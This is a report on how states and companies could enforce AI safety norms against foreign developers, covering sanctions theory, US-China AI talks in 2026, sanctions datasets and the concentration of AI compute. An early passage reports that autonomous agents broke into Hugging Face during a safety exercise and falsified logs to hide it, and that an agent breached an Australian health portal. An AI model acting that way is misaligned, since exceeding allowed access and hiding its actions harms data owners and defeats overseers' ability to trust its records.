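# Who can enforce AI safety norms against others, and how the concentration of compute shapes enforcement

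## What it means to enforce an AI safety norm against someone else

An AI safety norm is a shared expectation or rule about how developers may build or deploy advanced AI, whether or not it is backed by law. Enforcing a norm means imposing consequences on those who break it. A government can do this with inspectors, fines and courts inside its own borders, but it has far fewer tools abroad. If a developer in another country trained a dangerous model in breach of an accepted rule, who could make it stop?

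This kind of trouble has already crossed borders. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The Australian government later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals, according to the American state broadcaster VOA. Australia has no inspectors in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. It can restrict what OpenAI sells to Australians or complain to the US government, but these steps have little effect unless OpenAI values the Australian market or the US government values Australia's goodwill.

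### Sanctions, threats and assurance

A sanction is a penalty that one actor imposes on another for doing something, or threatens in order to prevent it from doing so. The actor that threatens or imposes the penalty is the sender, and the other is the target. Either can be a state or a company. A ministry that refuses an export licence is a sender, and so is a cloud provider that closes a customer's account. The target may be the AI developer or the government of the country that hosts it. Pressure on a host government only helps if that government is able and willing to pressure the developer.

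Deterring an act is easier than getting a target to reverse one. To deter, the sender states the rule and the penalty, then waits. Making a target change course after it has acted is what Thomas Schelling, the economist who worked out much of the Cold War theory of threats, called "compellence". It is harder because the target has to back down in public, after spending the money, and may expect further demands once it has yielded, whereas a target that refrains can always claim it never meant to act.

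The gap is probably wider than usual with AI. Before training, a developer still needs chips, electricity and time, and a sender can interfere with any of them. After training, the product is the model's weights, a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy. A sender might force the developer to withdraw the model from sale, but would have great trouble confirming that no copy survived. If the developer had already published the weights, it could not undo the release even under pressure.

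Suppose a sender threatens to sanction a target for breaking a rule. The target would gain *B* by breaking the rule and lose *C* if sanctioned. Let *p* be the chance that the sender detects the breach and *q* the chance that it then carries out its threat. The target's expected gain from breaking the rule is *B* − *pqC*, so if complying spares it the sanction, it will comply when *pqC* > *B*.

Targets are not always safe when they comply, though. The sender may accuse them wrongly, or may want to hurt them for some other reason. If *s* is the chance of suffering the same sanction despite good behaviour, compliance has an expected cost of *sC*, and the condition becomes:

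(*pq* − *s*)*C* > *B*

Suppose, with invented figures, that *B* = 10, *C* = 40, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.8. When *s* is zero, the left side is 16 and the threat works. If *s* rises to 0.2, the left side drops to 8 and the target does better by breaking the rule, even though the sender is as powerful as before.

A threat is credible when the target believes the sender would carry it out after a breach, meaning that the target's estimate of *q* is high. Assurance is the target's confidence that it will not be sanctioned if it complies, so it corresponds to a low *s*. Retaliation, a cost the target imposes on the sender in return, works mainly by lowering *q*, because a sender that expects to suffer for its sanction has a reason to hold back. The model leaves out pride, domestic politics and miscalculation, all of which can decide real cases.

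### Why compute is easier to withhold than data or ideas

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, do this on many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months in large data centres.

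Such a company also needs data and ideas, but a foreign government can do little to restrict either. Text can be copied almost for free, and methods spread through published papers and people who change jobs, after which they can't be taken back. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that have to be manufactured and shipped, customs officers can count them, and each can be in only one data centre at a time. Few companies can make the most advanced ones. AI chips pass through several chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain that few actors control and that others cannot quickly replace. A government with authority over a chokepoint can use export controls, which legally require a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad, as the United States does with advanced AI chips.

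In the inequality, compute raises *C* because a developer that cannot get chips loses a great deal. It may also raise *p* because large stocks of chips are hard to hide. By itself, it does not affect *q* or *s*.

Withholding chips also has drawbacks as a means of enforcement. Chips already delivered keep working, and customers can rent capacity in another country over the internet without importing anything. A finished model needs far less compute to run than it took to train. Because the same chips can serve many purposes, cutting off a developer's supply stops its harmless projects along with the dangerous one. It also gives the target a reason to build its own supply. President Trump acknowledged this at a press conference on 20 November 2026, when he said of the Chinese that without American chips "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin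 but offers few results* (2026).

### The norms that exist to enforce in late 2026

Some jurisdictions, including the European Union (through its AI Act), California and New York, have binding laws that carry penalties. These laws reach a foreign developer mainly because it wants to do business there.

Frontier developers have also written rules for themselves. Their published safety frameworks typically set out which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. The company can rewrite its framework, and outsiders who object can do little beyond publicizing their objections unless a law makes the commitments binding.

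The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is another of these promises. Trump signed it with executives of six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". The US government might still punish a signatory that ignored the accord, since it buys from these companies and regulates them, but it would have to improvise the punishment. The accord does not bind any developer outside the United States.

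The main arrangement between governments is the one the United States and China have built over three summits in 2026. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments named the talks and added a channel for reporting incidents.

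The two governments' written accounts of September agree on substance but differ in vocabulary. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the Chinese State Council's statement, which both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House used "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and reported that both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese text kept "AI", and the foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* records.

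Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither government had explained what would count as an incident or what each would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Until they do, each government can share only what it happens to know about its own companies.

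US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had somewhat larger hopes for the US-China AI dialogue. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to use it to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier said the two sides could discuss uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

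What happened at the summit in Shenzhen on 19 November is harder to establish because the two sides left such different records. China issued an official readout. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the readout also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control.

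The White House had published no account of its own when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared just after the meeting. The American version therefore comes from interviews and a press conference:

- Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and that they "didn't get into the definition". The source for this is BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), an aggregator's summary of the interview, so the exact wording deserves some caution.
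- The next day he announced "joint guardrails" to reporters, without any detail on their content, their timing or how they would apply, as KJZZ noted.
- Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The military understanding is the most definite of these, but no written statement after the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments have not settled which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed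 "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

No penalty for a breach appears in the public record of the dialogue, the incident channel or the Shenzhen guardrails. A later text could add one, but for now a government that kept silent about a serious incident would lose some trust and face no other specified consequence.

Some proposals would keep the US-Chinese channel on AI incidents limited. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations that logogram published on Substack before the channel's details were public, proposed a voluntary channel for communication only, with no enforceable commitments. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, draws on the record of an existing US-Chinese forum on military safety at sea and concludes that such talks last when the meetings are regular and the scope stays narrow. This restraint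 is sound because a government that expects punishment for admitting an accident will admit fewer accidents. But it means the channel can at best improve *p*, the chance that others learn of a breach, and does not settle how they would respond.

Even that modest function needs staff and authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through, the two leaders' endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

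### Three motives for the same tools

A government can cut off a foreign developer's chips because the developer is reckless, because it competes with domestic companies, or because its models might serve a hostile army. The licence refusal looks the same in each case, but the developer can regain access through safer conduct only if recklessness was the reason.

American officials have been fairly open about how these motives mix. After the September summit Trump said, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot", and put the lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was arguing from advantage, and the argument would hold even if every Chinese laboratory were cautious. Bessent's reasoning is closer to safety. AsiaOne reported that he described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models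 that attackers were using in cyberattacks. Yet he recommended staying ahead, and named no change in Chinese behaviour that would make the lead unnecessary. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, interprets the American aim as managing risks jointly while the United States keeps its technological advantage. Global Times is Chinese state media, but Trump's remarks support a similar reading.

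One useful test is what the target would have to do to end the sanction. CNA reported that Trump suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. On that account, relief from American chip controls has little to do with safety, and a Chinese developer that adopted every safety practice would wait just as long. This means *s* is high in the inequality above. The controls are therefore good evidence of how much one state can coerce another through compute, but not of whether it could use that power to uphold a safety norm.

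Washington could try offering chips in return for verified safe conduct, which would give Chinese developers a reason to comply with a safety norm. But this would also make the norm vulnerable to trade disputes. Bessent has so far kept the issues separate, insisting that the understanding on military AI has "nothing to do with competition". Separating them may protect the understanding when the rivalry worsens, but it also means the United States isn't using its strongest leverage to enforce any safety rule. Three days before the leaders discussed guardrails in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that same week.

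## What makes a threat of sanctions credible when power is unequal

The inequality in the opening section took as given the probability that a target is sanctioned even if it complies and the probability that a sender carries out its threat. Both change when one side is much stronger. A slightly fuller model can break them down. The model is illustrative and its numbers are invented, so it can show how the terms depend on each other but not how large they are in real life.

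### The target's choice

As before, the target would gain *B* from breaking a safety norm, and the sender detects a breach with probability *p*. The loss from the sanction, earlier called *C*, is *L* here. Suppose the sender also misreads the evidence and accuses a compliant target with probability *f*, and that any accusation, right or wrong, leads to a sanction with probability *q*.

If false accusations are the only danger to a target that complies, the earlier *s* equals *fq*. With *fq* in its place, the condition for complying becomes:

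(*p* − *f*) × *q* × *L* ≥ *B*

A threat of sanctions deters only to the extent that *p*, the probability of accusing a violator, exceeds *f*, the probability of accusing a compliant actor. A sender that accuses everybody has *p* and *f* both equal to 1, so it deters nothing, however much damage it does.

Suppose *B* = 10, *L* = 40, *p* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05. If the target puts *q* at 0.8, the left side is 0.45 × 0.8 × 40 = 14.4, which is more than *B*, so it complies. If it puts *q* at 0.5, the left side is only 9 and it doesn't comply. The target complies once *q* is above about 0.56. The two cases differ only in how likely the target thinks the sender is to act, since the sender's strength and monitoring are the same in both.

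Some sanctions have nothing to do with an accusation. Let *g* be the chance that the sender will cut the target off whatever it does, for commercial or military reasons. The target's conduct then makes a difference only in the remaining 1 − *g* of cases, and the condition becomes:

(1 − *g*) × (*p* − *f*) × *q* × *L* ≥ *B*

If *q* is 0.8 and *g* is one third, the left side falls to 9.6. A developer that believes it has a one-in-three chance of losing its chips however it behaves therefore does better by breaking the norm.

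### The sender's choice

Punishing costs the sender something too. A government that withholds chips deprives its own exporters of sales, and the target may retaliate, as China threatened to do in November. Write *V* for what enforcement is worth to the sender, *k* for its own cost and *r* for the retaliation it expects. It carries out the threat when:

*V* ≥ *k* + *r*

The target cannot see these values, so *q* is its estimate of the chance that this condition holds. Suppose it knows that *V* is 12 and *k* is 4, so the sender would accept retaliation of up to 8. If the target thinks the level of retaliation the sender expects is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, *q* is 0.8. If it thinks the range is 0 to 16, *q* is 0.5. In the example above, the target complies when *q* is 0.8 but not when it is 0.5.

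The sender's potential gain, *V*, may also be smaller than it looks. Once a dangerous model has been trained, much of the remaining gain comes from deterring the next developer, so a sender that expects few later cases has little reason to impose sanctions.

For Schelling, the central problem with threats was that they often commit the sender to something it would rather not do when the time comes. He argued that a sender can gain credibility by giving up some of its freedom to choose. American troops in West Berlin could not have held the city, but their presence meant that a Soviet attack would have killed Americans and made it very hard for Washington to stay out. A law that imposes a penalty automatically unless an official intervenes has a similar but milder effect. Schelling also suggested dividing a large threat into small steps, each of which would hurt the sender so little that the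 target can believe it. A chip supplier, for example, could delay one shipment before ending all sales.

He added that a threat must come with an assurance. A man with a gun who warns someone not to take another step must also persuade them that he won't shoot if they stop. In the model, a low *f* and a low *g* provide that assurance. Tying the sender's hands lowers neither, and an automatic penalty also falls on the wrongly accused unless they can appeal.

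### What a strong sender gains and loses

A sender that controls most of the supply can impose a larger *L* because the target has few alternative suppliers. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model a "hegemon", a dominant state that pressures others by threatening to alter trade or financial ties. The forces that make integration profitable, such as economies of scale, also increase the hegemon's power by making other partners poor substitutes for it. Clayton and colleagues find that this power rises disproportionately as the hegemon approaches control of an input's entire supply.

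So a fairly small alternative source of supply can greatly weaken a threat. In the base example with *q* at 0.8, the target complies only if *L* is at least 27.8. A target that could recover about 31% of its loss of 40 through other suppliers or its own stocks would no longer be deterred.

Concentration also reduces the number of parties that have to agree. Suppose any one of three suppliers could meet the target's needs alone, so a sanction works only if all three join. If the target thinks each would join with probability 0.8, independently, the chance that all three do is 0.51. The left side is then 9.2, and the target does not comply. With a single supplier and the same probability of 0.8, the left side would be 14.4.

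These gains come with a loss of assurance, because a supplier with a near-monopoly can come back next year with another demand and the target can do little to stop it. Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon can benefit from committing to limit its own coercion, because others will then join its economic network and its power will last. Such a promise is hard to make believable, since the strength that makes it valuable also leaves few outsiders able to enforce it. Domestic courts and legislatures might help where they can overrule the executive.

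A target without assurance has a reason to become self-sufficient, and the model gives a rough measure of its strength. Even a target that always complies expects to lose (*g* + (1 − *g*)*fq*)*L*. With *q* at 0.8, this loss is 1.6 when *g* is zero and 9.3 when *g* is 0.2, so the target would give up nearly six times as much in the second case to end its dependence. If it succeeds, *L* falls for every future threat, including those made for good safety reasons.

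Clayton and colleagues describe the same reaction across many countries. Each country can protect itself by relying less on the hegemon, but when all do so without coordination, they fragment the world economy more than is efficient. The researchers also estimate that diversifying the inputs of a few key sectors would provide much of the security at little overall cost. They focus mainly on financial services, which they identify as the basis of American power (for China it is manufacturing). Their finding about diversification may not apply to AI chips, whose key inputs are the hardest to obtain elsewhere.

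### How often sanctions have worked

There is no dataset of sanctions for breaking AI safety norms to test this on. Political scientists do have a century of economic sanctions between states to study, but they disagree about what the record shows.

The best-known collection of sanctions cases is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) expanded to 174 case studies. The dispute over its success rate concerns the 1990 edition, which covered 115 episodes since 1914. That edition scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success. By that measure, 40 episodes succeeded, or about 34%.

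In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 cases counted as successes and accepted five. He attributed 18 to force, meaning military defeat, the threat of it, or a foreign-sponsored coup or assassination. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concessions demanded. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were indeterminate. Some of his corrections are hard to dispute. One supposed success was India's 1948 sanctions against the princely state of Hyderabad, which Indian troops conquered in four days. Another was the League of Nations' 1925 sanctions against Greece, but the League had rejected economic sanctions in favour of a naval demonstration.

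Under his stricter standard, Pape credits sanctions only where no other explanation is more credible, so where a government faced both economic and military pressure, he often credits the military pressure. This standard suits his question of whether sanctions can work alone, but it is less suited to finding out whether they help. Elliott, a co-author of the original study, contested his reading, and the exchange continued in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

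Pape's definitions are at least as useful for AI as his count. He distinguishes sanctions, which aim to change a government's political behaviour, from trade wars, which aim at better terms of trade, and from strategic embargoes, which deny an adversary critical goods to delay its military progress. A strategic embargo isn't coercive in his sense because it doesn't depend on what the target does. American chip controls on China look much more like a strategic embargo than a sanction, because safer conduct by China would not get them lifted.

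A larger dataset gives a more favourable picture. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases in which one or more states threatened or imposed sanctions to change another state's behaviour. Researchers searched news archives for possible cases, then wrote and coded a summary of each. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in 567.

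The success rate depends heavily on the definition:

- If only partial or full acquiescence by the target counts, there were 384 successes. That is 27.2% of all cases, or 37.5% of the 1,024 with a known outcome.
- If negotiated settlements count as well, there were 576 successes, which is 40.8% of all cases or 56.3% of those with a known outcome.

A negotiated settlement usually means that the sender gave something up too. That may be a good result in a tariff dispute, but with a safety norm it could mean that the developer runs half the required tests. Whether that is a success depends on what the skipped tests would have found.

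Two features of the data further limit the comparison. Nearly half the cases (48%) are pure trade disputes, which Pape excludes. Cases with a known end lasted 2.43 years on average, and only about half of them ended within a year. A developer can finish a training run in weeks or months, so a sanction that takes two years to work might change the developer's policy but would come too late to stop the model that prompted it.

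Using the strict definition, sanctions by several states succeeded in 51% of the cases with known outcomes, against 31% for sanctions by one state. This seems to count against the advantage of a single strong sender, though coalitions may form more easily over causes that already have wide support or against isolated targets, and either would raise the success rate by itself. Cooperation also closes off alternative suppliers, which raises *L* in the model. A sole supplier of an essential input would already have that advantage, but it would lack the legitimacy that a coalition may bring.

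Neither collection supports confident forecasts about a new kind of case. Elliott warned in *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that the third edition's twelve economic and political variables explain little of the variation in outcomes and are difficult to generalise from. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) found in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* that existing studies had reached mixed conclusions about which factors make sanctions succeed.

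### Why threats may work where imposed sanctions fail

In most of the famous cases, such as the American embargo of Cuba, the target had already decided to hold out. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that these cases give a misleading picture of sanctions. A sanction hurts both sides, so both have a reason to settle before it starts. If each knew exactly what the other would accept, and the demand could be divided, senders would never need to impose sanctions, because either the sender would make no threat or the target would give in to it. Sanctions occur when one side has misjudged the other's resolve, neither can trust the other to keep a bargain, or the issue does not allow a compromise.

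To test this, Drezner needed threats that were recorded even when nobody carried them out. He found them in American trade, labour and environmental policy, where the law sets out a formal procedure for threatening other countries. He used 195 cases that other scholars had already compiled, and counted a case as a success only if the target made significant concessions and put them into practice.

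| Purpose of the American threat | Success when only threatened | Success when imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Opening foreign markets | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Enforcing core labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Raising environmental standards | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All cases | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The difference for market access just misses significance at the 10% level, but the others are clear. These differences do not mean that a sender would do better by never carrying out a threat. The targets in the right-hand column had already refused, so they were probably more stubborn to begin with. The threats in the left-hand column may also have worked because the United States sometimes did impose sanctions. In several environmental cases, the target gave way within days of imposition, once it realised the threat was real.

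Morgan and colleagues' broader data show a weaker version of the same pattern. Of their 576 successes (including negotiated settlements), 262 came at the threat stage. If unknown outcomes count as failures, threats alone succeeded in about 46% of cases, and imposed sanctions in 37%. Drezner's gap is more than twice as large, perhaps because the formal American procedures make threats unusually clear and the American market makes them unusually costly to ignore.

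The environmental cases are probably the closest available comparison to AI safety enforcement, because a powerful state demanded that others adopt and apply a rule about a risky activity and made access to its market depend on it. Pape would object that the stakes in such disputes are low and that governments resist much harder when security or national pride is involved. Drezner replies that asking a state to rewrite its domestic regulations is inherently political, and that higher stakes should make both threats and sanctions less successful without removing the difference between their success rates.

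Whether Drezner's or Pape's cases are the better guide to AI depends on how the target's government sees the technology. A middle-sized country asked to require safety tests on a commercial chatbot is much like Drezner's environmental targets. A great power asked to halt a model it considers vital to its army is closer to Pape's cases, in which sanctions have a poor record.

All these figures may miss the most important successes, because a government that never breaks a rule for fear of the penalty leaves no record. Where a standing law provides for sanctions, as the American laws on nuclear proliferation do, Morgan and colleagues deliberately left out countries that complied from the start. Including every country that had no thought of building a bomb would greatly exaggerate the power of threats. The choice is sensible, but it means their success rate covers disputes and not deterrence,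 on which an AI safety norm would mainly depend.

### Allies, rivals and the choice of whom to threaten

Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argues that a state's response to a threat of sanctions also depends on how much future conflict it expects with the sender. A state that expects many more disputes worries that conceding now will weaken its position in the next one, while an ally has less to fear. The paradox is that a sender is most willing to threaten its rivals, who will concede the least, and less willing to threaten allies, who would concede more.

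In the model, this is an extra loss from complying. If a rival would lose 5 in later bargaining by giving in, breaking the norm is in effect worth 15 to it. The left side, at 14.4, is then too small to make the rival comply, though it is still enough for an ally with the same technology and the same dependence on the sender's chips. The United States would therefore find it easier to enforce a safety norm on a developer in an allied country than on one in China, even if it could withhold the same number of chips from both.

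A country threatening sanctions can also choose whether to target a company or its government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of the advanced lithography machines used to produce chips. To stop ASML from selling to China, the United States can pressure the company directly or press the Dutch government to impose export controls.

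Their model has a small country with two industries. One depends entirely on the hegemon's goods. The other can also use a rival technology, such as telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, that becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. When the hegemon threatens these firms one by one, each considers only what it would itself lose by dropping the rival technology. It ignores that its departure makes the technology less useful to the remaining firms, and so makes them easier to pressure. The country's government would take this into account and resist more.

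The firms that a hegemon wants to influence may not need its goods very much. If another industry in the same country does depend on those goods, the hegemon can use that dependence to threaten the government and get the firms to change. In the model, this approach is better when the harm the hegemon wants to prevent is large, or when it has little direct leverage over the firms.

This could matter a good deal for AI. Losing access to American chips may not hurt a developer that trains on domestic ones, even if other industries in its country still depend on American software or finance. A country imposing sanctions could then put pressure on the developer only through its government. However, the model assumes a small economy whose government does not respond when the hegemon coerces its firms. Neither assumption fits China, and the result comes from a working paper that has not been peer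 reviewed.

### Competitors that punish each other

AI developers, as well as states, could impose sanctions. In an AI race, a careful developer might try to slow down a reckless one by refusing to share research or by reporting its misconduct. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models whether such behaviour would spread.

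In the model, developers compete in pairs for a very large prize. Each works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs more and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work proceeds at a higher speed, *v*. If an unsafe developer wins, a disaster wipes out all its gains with probability *d*. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, so successful strategies spread.

Two unsafe developers reach the prize *v* times as fast as two safe ones but lose it with probability *d*. They would both be better off working safely if (1 − *d*)*v* < 1, or *d* > 1 − 1/*v*. But a safe developer always loses a race against an unsafe one, so safety spreads unaided only if *d* > 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When *d* is between them, developers drift into unsafe work even though they would all be better off working safely.

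Han and colleagues then added developers that work safely and slow down any rival they saw cutting corners in the previous round, which also slows their own work. In the dilemma zone, this reduced unsafe work. It worked best when punishing slowed the punisher only a little and the rival a lot, but even very inefficient punishment could help. If the penalty slowed both sides equally and enough to stop them both, the punishing strategy had an advantage over unsafe work across the whole zone.

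Where the risk of disaster was low, unsafe work was better for everyone, but effective punishers suppressed it anyway. Developers that rewarded safe rivals by helping them go faster did not cause this over-regulation, though rewards were usually no better than punishment at reducing unsafe work in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while a technology's risk is unknown, and that the case for punishment is stronger once the risk is known to be high.

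The result supports the idea that competitors might discipline each other without a government, but the model leaves out most of what makes this difficult. Its punishers see correctly what their rivals did and act only against unsafe work, so *f* and *g* are both zero. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also slow down a competitor for selfish reasons, for example with a cyberattack, but set that possibility aside. A disaster in the model ruins the careless developer, whereas a real one might mostly hurt other people and leave the developer with less reason to be careful. All developers in the model also have equal capacity, and the paper leaves differences between small and large companies to later work.

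### Punishing the strongest

*Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) reports an experiment on unequal power to punish. Each member of a group decided how much money to put into a common account that benefited everyone. Individuals earned more by keeping their money, but the group earned the most if everyone contributed. Members could then pay to reduce the earnings of others. In the unequal version, the same payment reduced another player's earnings by more when some players made it than when others did.

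Nikiforakis and colleagues found that, when the average effectiveness of punishment was held constant, groups that mixed strong and weak punishers cooperated as well as groups of equals and were as efficient. The strong players punished more often and earned more, but contributed about as much as the others. This fits a remark by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, quoted at the start of the article, that a few very powerful actors can often establish a pattern of behaviour through their own punishments, even if nobody else helps.

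The higher earnings are also encouraging, because an enforcer that loses money may give up. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) point out in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* that in many two-player games, players who pay to punish finish with less than those who don't. This casts doubt on punishment where the other side can retaliate.

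These laboratory games offer little reassurance about states. The strong players were stronger by a fixed ratio, and the weak players could still punish them, though less effectively. Players in such games also know what counts as a contribution, whereas developers and governments dispute what counts as safe. A state could also respond to sanctions by building its own chip industry, an option that players in a game don't have.

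A weak sender may be unable to meet the compliance condition at all. Suppose a small country could impose a loss of at most 5 on the strongest developer, by closing its market or refusing to cooperate, while the developer would gain 10 from a breach. Even with perfect detection, no false accusations and complete certainty that the country would act, the left side of the condition is only 5, so better monitoring and greater resolve cannot make the threat sufficient. The developer's home government might also retaliate, in which case the small country may prefer to say nothing.

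Even the strongest states face threats of sanctions. Morgan and colleagues found that the United States was the primary sender in 48% of the cases in their data, but also the most frequent target, with 103 cases (7.3%). They do not report how often the threats against it succeeded, and their sources may have made American cases easier to find.

The same data include a case where a strong state threatened sanctions to resist enforcement of a norm. The International Criminal Court can try individuals for atrocities. The United States, which is not a member, threatened members with sanctions to make them sign treaties exempting Americans from prosecution. These threats account for 71 of the 186 disputes outside trade that began between 2000 and 2005. The state that is home to the leading AI developers could respond similarly to an international body with the power to inspect or penalise them.

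## Who holds the world's AI compute and the means to make more

How much a country or company can hurt a target by withholding compute depends on which part of the supply it controls. The state where a chip is located can seize it or cut its power, and the company that owns the chip can stop renting it out. In either case, the developer using the chip loses access to it. The countries and companies that make chips decide who gets new ones. The location, ownership, use and production of compute therefore need to be measured separately, and China's share on one of these measures is roughly double its share on another.

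Most public data on AI compute comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, began shipping in 2022. Epoch converts other chips by dividing their peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts one Google TPUv7 chip as about 2.3 H100s. The unit doesn't account for memory, software or the links between chips, so two fleets with the same rating may do quite different amounts of useful work.

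### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimates combine customs records with data on domestic production. The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that draws on the same data, puts it at 60 to 63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips, but these were weaker on average.

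Customs records are hard to use for counting AI chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that the international code for integrated circuits mixes AI chips with many others. American imports under the code for graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells, also fall far short of what production by Nvidia's supplier would imply. Many of these chips presumably enter the country inside finished servers. *Trade in AI-Related Products* finds that Mexico and Taiwan account for about half of all US trade in AI-related products, and that Mexico matters for both imports and exports. Anyone using these records has to avoid counting the same chip twice as it crosses borders.

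Researchers can also count data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled more than 500 systems from public information, but such a list omits any site that nobody has written about. For this reason, the Federal Reserve treats the Chinese figures in Epoch's data on large computing clusters as lower bounds.

### Who owns them and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These five American companies are hyperscalers, meaning they have very large fleets of data centres. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. The five companies' 71% share is close to the 72% of compute located in the United States only by coincidence, because American companies also build data centres abroad and the ownership data does not track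 location.

Epoch AI estimates chip ownership by first working out total sales from company accounts and analysts' reports. It then divides the chips among buyers using disclosures, media reports and outside estimates, and runs simulations to get a range for each buyer. Chip makers often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, so some chips in the count are not yet running.

The companies that train the best-known models own little of this compute. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it agreed to take over all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI). Google and SpaceX both compete with Anthropic, so they have a commercial reason to cut off its access, apart from any safety concern.

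Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much four of these developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

- OpenAI used 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million).
- Anthropic used 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million).
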